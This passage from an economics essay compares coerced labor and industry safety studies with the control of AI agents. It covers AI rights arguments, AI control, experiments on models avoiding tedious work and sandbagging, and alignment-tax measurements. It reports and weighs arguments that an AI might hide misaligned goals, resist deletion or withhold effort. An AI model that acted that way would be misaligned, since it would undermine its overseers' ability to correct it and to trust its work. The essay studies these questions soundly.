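With this estimate, freeing one person lowers output by $20, from $60 to $40, and lowers the cost of labor by $380, from $420 to $40. The economy gains $360 a year even though it grows less cotton. For 4 million people, the gain is $1.44 billion, about 35% of US GDP in 1860. They also report a much larger gain, which values enslaved people's lives by the average American income, more than three times as high. Counting only some of the costs of slavery gives smaller gains:

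| Basis for the cost of enslavement | Yearly cost per person | Gain per person freed | Total gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay offered for gang labor after the war | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus pay for hours outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

For the $420 figure, Hornbeck and Logan assume that a life in slavery is about as great a loss as death. They defend this with testimony from formerly enslaved people, many of whom said they would rather die than return. But the method is based on the money free workers accept for taking small risks, and applying it to a lifetime of bondage is a large extrapolation. They acknowledge that the figure could be too high or too low.

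The lowest figure counts only the hard work, leaving out violence, the separation of families and everything else. It still implies a gain, though not a very secure one. The $30 that the owner keeps implies an average price of about $430 per enslaved person, while the actual average in 1860 was closer to $750. If the higher price reflected what owners were earning from each person's work, the smallest gain would shrink to less than 2% of GDP. Hornbeck and Logan argue that buyers were partly paying for expected growth in the value of the people they bought.

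GDP includes none of this gain because it does not measure the value of rest or of reuniting with family. In Allen and colleagues' model of the 1860 economy, however, national output rises after abolition because freed people can move into better jobs. Hornbeck and Logan leave out these moves and assume that freed people keep earning $40 a year, while average income in the country was about $130.

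### How a wasteful system survived

Most enslaved people could not buy their freedom, even though it was worth far more to them than slavery was worth to their owners. Freedom was worth hundreds of dollars a year to an enslaved person, but that value was not money they could pay with. By Hornbeck and Logan's averages, a freed person who earned $40 a year and spent $30 on living could pay at most $10, while the owner was making $30. Hardly any lender would have advanced the money.

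Competition between slaveholders could not fix this either. An owner who freed people lost $30 a year per person, while a rival who kept people enslaved did not have to pay for the harm. Slavery could therefore be terrible for the economy as a whole, profitable for slaveholders and stable in a competitive market. An earlier draft, Hornbeck and Logan (2023), compares the harm to that of carbon emissions, which also do great harm without reducing anyone's measured output.

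Russian serfdom reduced output that landlords could have shared in. A landlord who credibly promised never to raise the dues might have collected more in the long run, and a few did manage this. But serfs had no legal way to enforce such a promise, and they could not move to a landlord known for keeping his word. Such promises remained uncommon for the two centuries of serfdom's harshest form, although they would probably have spread if landlords had had to compete for workers.

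Hornbeck and Logan calculate that slaveholders would have borne the full cost of slaveholding if they had been taxed $360 a year for each enslaved person, twelve times the $30 a year they kept per person. Under such a tax, owners would have lost money on almost everyone they held, and competition would have pushed them to free people instead of buying more.

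## Competition and safety in other industries

Competition between slaveholders rewarded harsh treatment because the owners did not bear the consequences of the harm. In modern industries, the effect of competition on safety also seems to depend on who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. Studies of car inspections, airlines and nuclear power plants have reached quite different results.

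### Car inspections

New York State requires emissions tests for most cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. In the late 2000s the state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. But they could compete by passing more cars, since car owners want to pass. When a dirty car passes, people nearby breathe its exhaust.

Most of these garages also do repairs, which can bring in over $2,000 a year from a single car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. A strict garage therefore risked losing repair income worth much more than the test fee.

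Bennett and colleagues used 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to compare garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. For cars of the same model, age and mileage, each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means garages passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times as much effect. They estimate that competition added at least 39,000 passes over the four years. The dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions, so the extra pollution could be considerable.

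The main threat to this result is that garages cluster in busy places, where cars may differ in unmeasured ways. A difference in the rules for older and newer cars helps test for this. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has completed its self-checks. The state allowed two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars. If the cause were cleaner cars in busy neighborhoods, newer cars would probably have passed more often too.

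Another check uses garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that these garages did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. But their estimates imply that the pass rate at these garages fell by about 0.8 points with each nearby garage, when it should hardly have changed because they don't compete for customers. Something other than competition probably affects test results in areas with many garages, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that competition caused the leniency.

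Sweden's car inspection firms have fewer reasons to be lenient, because they may not do repairs or any other business and they set their own prices. A partly state-owned company had a monopoly until July 2010, when the government let private firms in. The number of stations then rose from about 190 to 422 in five years. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million tests from this period and found that stations with more rivals still passed more cars.

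An earlier version of their paper, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), estimates that one extra rival raises the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. Almost 30% of Swedish cars failed inspection, so this is roughly 1.5 to 3 extra passes for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect looks larger than in New York, but the figures are hard to compare because a Swedish station's rivals could be many miles away.

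Habte and Holm compared each station with itself over time, and used local population to predict how many rivals it would face. This method could mislead them if growing towns also attracted people with better cars. Inspectors under competition may also have stopped failing cars for trivial faults, which would do little harm. Pass rates alone can't show whether that happened. Habte also found that competition led stations to stay open longer. Customers therefore got both longer hours and an easier pass, and presumably liked both.

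### Airlines

Airline passengers want well-maintained planes, but they can't see how well an airline maintains them. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue). The lag matters because the cost of an accident could itself lower profits in the year it happens.

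Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relationship was stronger in comparisons of each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely that the whole pattern arises because good managers make some airlines both safer and more profitable.

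The relationship was strongest among small airlines, where each extra point of margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents, and there was no clear relationship among the largest airlines. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be due to chance, but Rose found a similar and much clearer difference in reports of less serious incidents. Large airlines may find it easier to pay for maintenance in a bad year, or the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely.

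Rose measured profits rather than competition, which is the main limit on using this study here. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, even though competition usually lowers profits and so could make small airlines less safe.

Later research mostly agrees that financial pressure affects airline safety, though not always in a simple way. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe*, review several studies that also found more accidents at less profitable airlines, and one that found no relationship. Brigham Young University describes a study by its researcher Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were far above or far below their targets. Each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who can only just reach a target may have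 the most reason to save on maintenance, while those who have missed it by a wide margin gain little.

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that US airlines had more accidents and incidents when fuel prices and interest rates rose. The evidence suggested that managers' decisions explained this more than employees' stress did. Stamolampros also reviews research on what a crash costs an airline. In one study, the average loss was only 1% of the airline's stock market value. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, airlines that flew the same model even gained market share. Passengers may do little to punish an unsafe airline even if they care a great deal about safety.

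### Nuclear power

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that largely covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, which are a sign of a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Other researchers had found that the sold reactors produced substantially more electricity after the sales, so the owners had not made them safer by running them less.

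Hausman suggests that the owners became more careful because a shutdown now cost them more. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is shut down. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, each of which costs $15 to produce and sells for $40. Each day of shutdown then costs the owner $600,000, not counting repairs. A utility with regulated prices could pass much of this loss on to its customers. Selling a reactor therefore raised *s*, the owner's share of the loss in the break-even rule for loosening control.

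But the improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect lost statistical significance when they excluded 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It is safer to conclude that production rose and neither side found a significant decline in safety. The events are so rare, however, that the studies could have missed a modest decline.

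None of these measures directly captures the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small problems are also less likely to have a meltdown, which is plausible but hard to check. The law limits what an owner would have to pay after a catastrophe. Hausman adds that owners have a strong reason to be careful only if a regulator can shut down unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold for a plant about to close. An owner with little future revenue to protect has less reason to pay for repairs, and the same may be true of Rose's small, unprofitable airlines.

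### Why the results differ

Three features could account for most of the difference between these industries.

| | Do customers want the safeguard? | Does a failure stop the firm's revenue? | Can an outside body see violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspection | No, they want to pass | No | Sometimes, through audits |
| Airlines | Yes, but they can't judge it | Partly | Partly, through inspections |
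| Nuclear power | They rarely know which plant supplies them | Yes, during a shutdown | Yes, and it can close the plant |

Three industries can't show how much each feature matters, since they also differ in many other ways. Comparisons within the studies are more informative.

The Swedish results suggest that customers' wishes matter a lot. Inspectors there had no repair business to protect and could compete on price, but their customers still wanted to pass. In New York, competition had little effect on the pass rate of luxury cars. Their owners presumably wanted to pass as much as other drivers, but they were less likely to switch garages. A customer's wish to avoid a safeguard therefore puts pressure on a firm mainly when the customer is willing to switch firms.

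The nuclear sales are the best test of whether lost revenue makes a firm careful. The same federal regulator oversaw the sold and unsold reactors, but a shutdown cost the new owners more. Lei and Tsai found little or no improvement in safety, so the test is only weak evidence that revenue matters. It does show that the reward for output can rise a lot without a visible decline in safety.

Better monitoring can reduce the effect of competition. For New York's newer cars, a stricter limit on unset indicators made cheating harder, and competition had almost no measurable effect, even though owners had the same reasons to want a pass and the garages had the same rivals. Audits seem to have been less effective. The state carried out nearly 7,000 in 2010, and these audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 garages' licenses and suspend 109. Khadivar and colleagues also found fewer accidents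 among airlines from countries with stronger law enforcement, although such countries may be safer for other reasons.

Lost revenue and outside monitoring can also work together to discourage neglect. Electricity customers would not notice a neglected valve in a power plant, but if a regulator finds it and closes the plant, the owner loses revenue.

### Harm to users and harm to strangers

If an AI agent deletes its user's files, the user can stop paying for it at once, which makes the failure somewhat like a reactor breakdown. If an agent's errors are rare or are discovered months later, airlines are probably a better comparison, because customers will care about safety but won't be able to tell which agent is safer.

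An agent that harms strangers is more like a lenient garage. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to write hundreds of fake reviews. The owner wants the reviews, the developer keeps getting paid, and the people misled are not the developer's customers. A developer whose agent refuses may lose the shop owner to a competitor, as a strict garage may lose a driver. A regulator could discourage such leniency if it could see records of what agents do and penalize the developer or the shop owner. The inspection studies don't show how many developers would loosen such a constraint, because the garages competed under government rules and could lose their licenses.

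## Does the comparison with coerced labor fit AI?

People who worked under threat often held back effort that nobody could see, whereas a reactor doesn't run more slowly because an inspector is present. If AI agents resemble those people, a firm that controls them tightly loses some of their effort as well as the time it spends on approvals. The firm might then get more work out of an agent by giving it some freedom and a share of what it earns. If agents don't hold back effort in this way, slavery and serfdom are poor guides to what an AI company loses through tight control.

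### AI systems as unfree workers

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein compare AI systems to unfree workers in their Windfall Trust essay. They write that a developer could delete a system that refused to work.

Besides less effort and innovation, they expect many systems to do the wrong job, because the owner decides where a system works. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic, even if it would be most useful there. They also expect a loss of legal accountability. A court can't collect damages from a system that owns nothing, and nobody can enforce a contract with it, so the law can influence it only through a person or company.

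Besides Russian emancipation, they cite an estimate that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. But East Germans earned wages, and their whole economy was centrally planned, so we can't tell from the gap how much effort workers held back because they were unfree.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that unfree labor could last a long time because its profits gave a small group a strong interest in defending it. This is a reason to doubt that markets will free AI.

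Salib and Goldstein imagine that AI systems with rights end up with half of all resources, and argue that people still gain once GDP is more than double what it would otherwise have been. If rights raised economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, that would take about 36 years. A country might accept that, but a firm that let its agents keep half of their earnings would need their output to double just to break even, while its rivals kept everything their agents earned. They also suggest that developers could receive a share of what freed systems earn. If that share were 80%, the firm would break even with a 25% rise in output.

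A firm could promise its agents a share without a new law, but the agents couldn't enforce the promise, just as Russian serfs couldn't enforce a landlord's promise not to raise their dues. So if Salib and Goldstein are right about the losses, their essay is an argument for legislation, and it gives little reason to expect competition to produce the same result.

### What an owner might concede

Competition could still lead owners to loosen control without giving it up. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, economist Robin Hanson reviews the literature on slavery and treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which owners combined in different ways. Under "full control", owners used the threat of pain to force specific actions, as in mines and on galleys. Under "mixed control", they rarely used pain, left many details to the worker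 and let the worker keep some income. Mixed control was more common in complex jobs and where people could easily escape or do damage. Some owners instead let people live fairly freely while paying off a debt, or sold them their freedom.

Owners often kept people enslaved when they could have freed them in exchange for a debt. Hanson infers from this that slavery was sometimes "locally efficient", meaning that it used labor efficiently if one ignores its wider costs to society. This inference is weak because hardly anyone would lend an enslaved person the price of their freedom. Hanson mentions such failures of credit but thinks it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations, a claim that economic historians dispute.

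Hanson applies this to "ems", simulated minds that might one day be copied from human brains. Most of their jobs would be complex, so full control would work badly, and Hanson expects debt to serve investors about as well as slavery. But if slavery were legal, owners could fill a whole sector with copies of one productive enslaved em. They would need to find only one that worked well under coercion, so the typical em's willingness to do so would hardly matter.

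Copying matters just as much for language models. Hanson's point about motivation is harder to apply to them, because an em would inherit the human dislike of pain and of working for someone else's benefit, while a language model gets its dispositions from human writing and its developer's choice of training.

### Motives that developers choose

Employers pay wages partly because they can't change what employees want. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that designers can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. If training produces a model that works hard without any reward for itself, the firm loses nothing by not paying it.

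But training is imprecise. Hadfield and Koh compare the rewards used in training to a contract that can't cover every situation. The developer rewards what it can measure and may not get the behavior it wants. For example, an agent might learn to produce reports that look thorough to a grader but contain mistakes. This is also a principal-agent problem, but the remedy is better training or checking, and letting the agent keep its earnings would not help if it had never learned to want them.

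Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe another difference in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. If an AI company has a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, it will want to shut down, replace or reprogram that system if it can have one with 80% overlap. This seems to weaken their case about effort, because a developer that notices a model shirking can replace it everywhere at once.

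Salib and Goldstein are more concerned that a capable system would resist. In their model, people and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A threat of punishment can't deter a system that already expects deletion. They argue that contract and property rights could change this by making years of peaceful trade worth more than a successful attack.

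They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, but assuming a different order would produce a different game. The model also concerns the risk of violent conflict and does not predict how hard an agent will work. Its clearest lesson about competition is that the company gets the benefit of replacing a misaligned system, while everyone shares the risk that the system fights back.

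Salib and Goldstein also expect AGI to be harder and more expensive to watch and punish than people are. Today's agents are easier to watch in some ways. Software can record every command, and a firm can run copies of an agent on the same task hundreds of times while changing one condition, which no plantation owner could do with a person. But a record of what an agent did doesn't show how well it could have done, and such records will be less useful if agents become much more capable than whoever checks them.

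### Hidden goals and bank tellers

Matthew Barnett makes a related argument about honesty in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). If people can shut down or retrain an AI system for having the wrong goals, the system has a reason to hide them. Barnett's example is an AI that is about as capable as a person and wants as many paperclips as possible. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly, which would be safer for it than theft or fraud. If an AI turned out to share human goals, people would lose little by giving it rights, because it could donate its income to them.

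Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, objected that rights only move the line between what an AI may and may not do, and compared the proposal to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. An AI that can own property might still gain from polluting, evading taxes or stockpiling weapons, and would still have a reason to do so secretly.

Barnett replied that people with very different goals mostly trade peacefully, because good institutions make crime a poor way to get what they want. Byrnes thinks most people follow the rules because they care about fitting in, and never seriously look for profitable crimes. Institutions that can cope with perhaps 1% of people lacking this motive might fail if nearly everyone lacked it. Barnett and Byrnes disagree about how much of human honesty comes from incentives, and the history of coerced labor can't settle this because it involves only humans.

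AI control is the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Buck Shlegeris, whom Barnett's post names as one of the field's advocates, compared it in a June 2025 comment to the procedures that make it hard for bank tellers to steal. Tellers earn a salary and can quit, so a firm can have strict safeguards without relying on unpaid or forced work. Shlegeris would like AI companies to pay their AI systems and also prevent them from misusing their access.

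Most of the constraints that firms put on agents, such as sandboxes and spending limits, resemble a locked vault much more than a whip, and there is no obvious reason why they would make an agent less diligent. But Shlegeris thinks companies may well use control to enslave AI systems, and may never pay them. Barnett doubts that payment would work without legal rights, because a system that admitted to having different goals would have no guarantee that it could ever spend the money.

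### Do models hold back?

Several experiments have tested parts of the claim that AI systems withhold effort. In one that Salib and Goldstein helped supervise, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026, *AI Revealed Preferences*) asked 20 models to choose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Each model faced 900 of these choices.

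Among tasks with the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before they answer and 0.58 among nine that answer without such reasoning, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

This is some of the better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view, because developers have no obvious reason to train models to avoid dull work. But the experiment allowed the models to do less, and a customer who needs 160 words in alphabetical order doesn't normally offer to accept 80. The experiment didn't test whether models sort carelessly when they have no choice, or whether payment would make them choose the longer list.

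Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen had AI agents summarize repetitive documents and treated the agents more and more harshly. The experiment included 3,680 sessions, according to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*. ThePrint reports that the agents, which ran on models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, complained about inequality and demanded collective bargaining rights. The agents may have been imitating the human writing that language models learn from, which includes many complaints about bad jobs. An agent that complains can also still write a good summary.

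Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested incentives more directly. They first had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the models' other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged the quality of the entries without seeing the promise.

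The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version to the second, leaving out ties. If the difference in the prompt didn't matter, the figure would be about 50%.

| First version | Second version | First version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | Prompt doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
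| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | Prompt names no cause | 40.5% |

Promising something the model appears to value made almost no difference, so a manager who wanted better work from one of these models should ask for it. However, the money went to other people, so the promises were not wages, and the models may not have believed that any sponsor existed.

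In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models, including GPT-4o, that they would earn $1,000 for completing a task. The offer raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose that task, but attempts to increase motivation did not consistently improve the work. Telling models that a task was too hard and that their effort made no difference did reduce effort and quality. But that prompt also included the words "no point in trying hard", which the models might have treated as an instruction.

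Other studies suggest that models' answers about money are an unreliable guide to how they act. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers offered models coin rewards that sometimes conflicted with the content they preferred, and the models differed in how they responded. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have picked whichever option paid more coins without giving up anything they valued.

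Models sometimes give worse help than they could, which researchers call sandbagging if it is deliberate. The harmful causes in the table had this effect. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports a milder example, in which a model gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user stressed about an upcoming bank robbery than to one stressed about an exam. This may be a side effect of training models not to help with harm. The behavior looks more like reluctance to help with a crime than a worker's response to not being paid.

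*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examined five models in three settings. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences influenced their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. The study did not measure sandbagging directly.

A wage can motivate only a system with fairly stable wants, and the evidence that AI models have them is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On professional tasks, however, this trend largely disappeared when they left out models that tended to pick an option because of its position. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), by Yamin and colleagues, found only moderate coherence,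 according to Wang and colleagues.

Palmer (2025) had AI models divide money in simple games. Most split it equally, but changing the wording or directly adjusting their internal processing reliably made them keep more. An employer who could change what a worker wants this easily would have little reason to bargain over pay.

These experiments give little support to the claim that current models work less hard because they keep nothing. But the experiments used short tasks, and none gave a model money or computing power that it could keep and spend over months. A system with lasting goals and resources of its own might behave differently. If the aversion to tedious work keeps growing with capability, firms may have to train against it or check dull work more carefully.

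### Feature by feature

The comparison with coerced labor is closer in some respects than in others.

| Feature | Coerced workers | Current AI agents | Effect on the case for loosening control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of motivation | Their own needs, families and hopes of freedom | Training and instructions | Weaker, because pay may not raise effort |
| Observability | Pace was visible in a field gang, but care was not | Software can record every action, but flaws in the work may stay hidden | Weaker for simple tasks, unclear for complex ones |
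| Care-intensity | Low in much field work, high in crafts and management | High in much software and research work | Stronger, if agents respond to control with careless work |
| Outside options | Escape, usually at great risk | No legal right to quit or work elsewhere | Weaker, because no employer has to compete for the agent's consent |
| Cost of replacement | High, about $750 on average in the South in 1860 | Low for another copy, high for training a new model | Weaker, because a firm can switch to a more compliant model |
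| Who bears the harm | Mainly the workers and their families | Users and strangers, and possibly the AI systems | Stronger for a firm that ignores harm to others |

Care-intensity is the feature that most supports Salib and Goldstein's argument. A hidden bug in a program is much like a weak joint in a cabinet that the customer discovers years later, and by Fenoaltea's account of coerced work, threats would be a bad way to prevent it. But in that account, carelessness comes from anxiety and resentment, and nobody has shown that a permission system causes anything similar in an AI agent. If bad work is hard to detect, that is a reason to give the agent more freedom only if freedom improves its work, and otherwise it is a reason to check the work more.

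Replacement costs affect treatment as well as output. High slave prices gave owners a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, but a firm that ends one copy of an agent can start another for very little money. If AI systems can be harmed, their market value will therefore give them little protection.

Ignoring harm also affects control differently in the two cases. Under slavery, most of the harm came from control, so owners who ignored it controlled people more harshly. With AI agents, much of the harm that worries safety researchers comes from too little control and falls on users or strangers. A firm that ignores this harm will tend to loosen control too much, even if its agents would work just as hard under tighter rules.

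## Experiments on what safety training costs

Even if AI agents don't hold back effort, safety training could make them worse at their work, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can also change how it handles other tasks. In recent experiments, the loss ranged from nothing to two-thirds of a model's accuracy, depending mostly on the training method.

### How researchers measure the tax

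Researchers measure an alignment tax by training a copy of a model to behave safely, then giving both versions the same tests on unrelated work, such as mathematics. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the original model's score minus the safer model's score, so a drop from 60% to 55% is a tax of 5 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference but counts any improvement as zero, so the tax can't be negative.

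The measured effect of safety training on a model's abilities depends heavily on the choice of tests. Sun and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) went from an average of 73.35 to 73.84 on five benchmarks after their safety training. One of the five, the mathematics test AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model solved one more of these problems after the training, and without it the average would have slipped to about 73.2. On MMLU, a much larger test of general knowledge, the same model lost 3.1 points.

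Extra training can also hide how much ability a model loses through safety training. Sun and colleagues mix mathematics and coding problems into their safety training, but they compare the result with the original model, which got no such practice. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 39.8% to 33.7% with the practice problems and to 30.1% without them. The fairest comparison would be with a model that got the same practice but no safety training, and it might show a larger loss than either of these.

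Limits on output length can distort the scores too. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) capped each answer at 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Before any safety training, its reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one large benchmark, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size. The cap is a likely reason. If so, later changes in the model's score could partly reflect longer or shorter answers rather than changes in ability.

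A mathematics test also can't reveal that a model has become too cautious, because nothing in a geometry problem looks dangerous.

### Training on human feedback

The first well-known measurements came from studies of models trained on people's ratings of their answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that this training lowered the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on some language benchmarks. Mixing in some of the original training data recovered much of the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that scores fell for small models and rose for large ones. A later study by Lin and colleagues, summarized in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found losses in translation, reading comprehension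 and question answering.

Companies adopted the method despite these losses because it also made the models much easier to use. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions. Training on human feedback taught models to answer. A customer who had struggled to get a usable reply would hardly notice a drop of a few points on translation tests, which helps explain why most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT. Competition therefore favored this training regardless of its effect on safety.

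Too much training on human preferences can make a model worse at other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run in which the model's reward for helpfulness kept rising while its performance in programming contests fell. In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

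The largest losses appeared when researchers added safety training to models that had already learned to reason. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They compared two datasets that pair harmful questions with safe responses, training the model for five passes over 1,000 examples. The responses in SafeChain contain long chains of thought about the request, while those in DirectRefusal contain the same short thought every time, followed by a refusal.

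They then tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 other questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
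| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and accuracy seemed unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

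Results for two other models suggest that the trade-off is less regular than that. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science test score by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer. A large drop in score is therefore not evidence that the safety training worked.

### Cheaper ways to train for safety

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own writing. Xie and colleagues tested this idea by having a model rewrite safety examples in its own words before training it on them. With the original DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B's average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten ones, it fell to 48.7%, and its safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting removed about three-quarters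 of the accuracy loss, but the remaining 9 points are still considerable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly has models generate their own safety examples, and also reports a better balance between safety and reasoning.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal examples but limited how much of the model the training could alter. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Ordinary training can independently change all 25 million numbers in a 5,000 by 5,000 grid. Xue and Mirzasoleiman built the change to each grid they trained from one column and one row, which together have only 10,000 adjustable numbers for a grid of this size.

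On three DeepSeek models, ordinary training improved safety but reduced accuracy, as Huang and colleagues had found. The restricted method made the models about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight drops in some cases and improvements in others. Both methods used the same models and examples, so most of the accuracy loss must have come from the training method. The test did not include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so the safety gains may be less robust than they look.

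Sun and colleagues instead correct each step of training. The safety examples push the model's parameters in a direction g, and the reasoning problems push them in a direction r. When these conflict, so that the product g · r is negative, they replace g with

**g′ = g − (g · r / |r|²) r**

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo progress on reasoning. As in Young's geometric picture of the alignment tax, the developer gives up some safety to keep a capability intact. The capability is protected only approximately, for small steps, and only on the kinds of problem in the training mix. The claim to have eliminated the tax is therefore too strong, as the fall in the 7-billion-parameter model's coding score shows. But that model's average over all five benchmarks fell by only 0.7 points, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93.

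*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones, improved both safety and reasoning, whereas training on example answers made reasoning worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety method that adds synthetic documents to a model's original training data and only marginally affects its abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces performance. By that standard, the prospects for safety training improved considerably between early 2025 and late 2026. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that safety makes a model less useful.

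### The cost of readable reasoning

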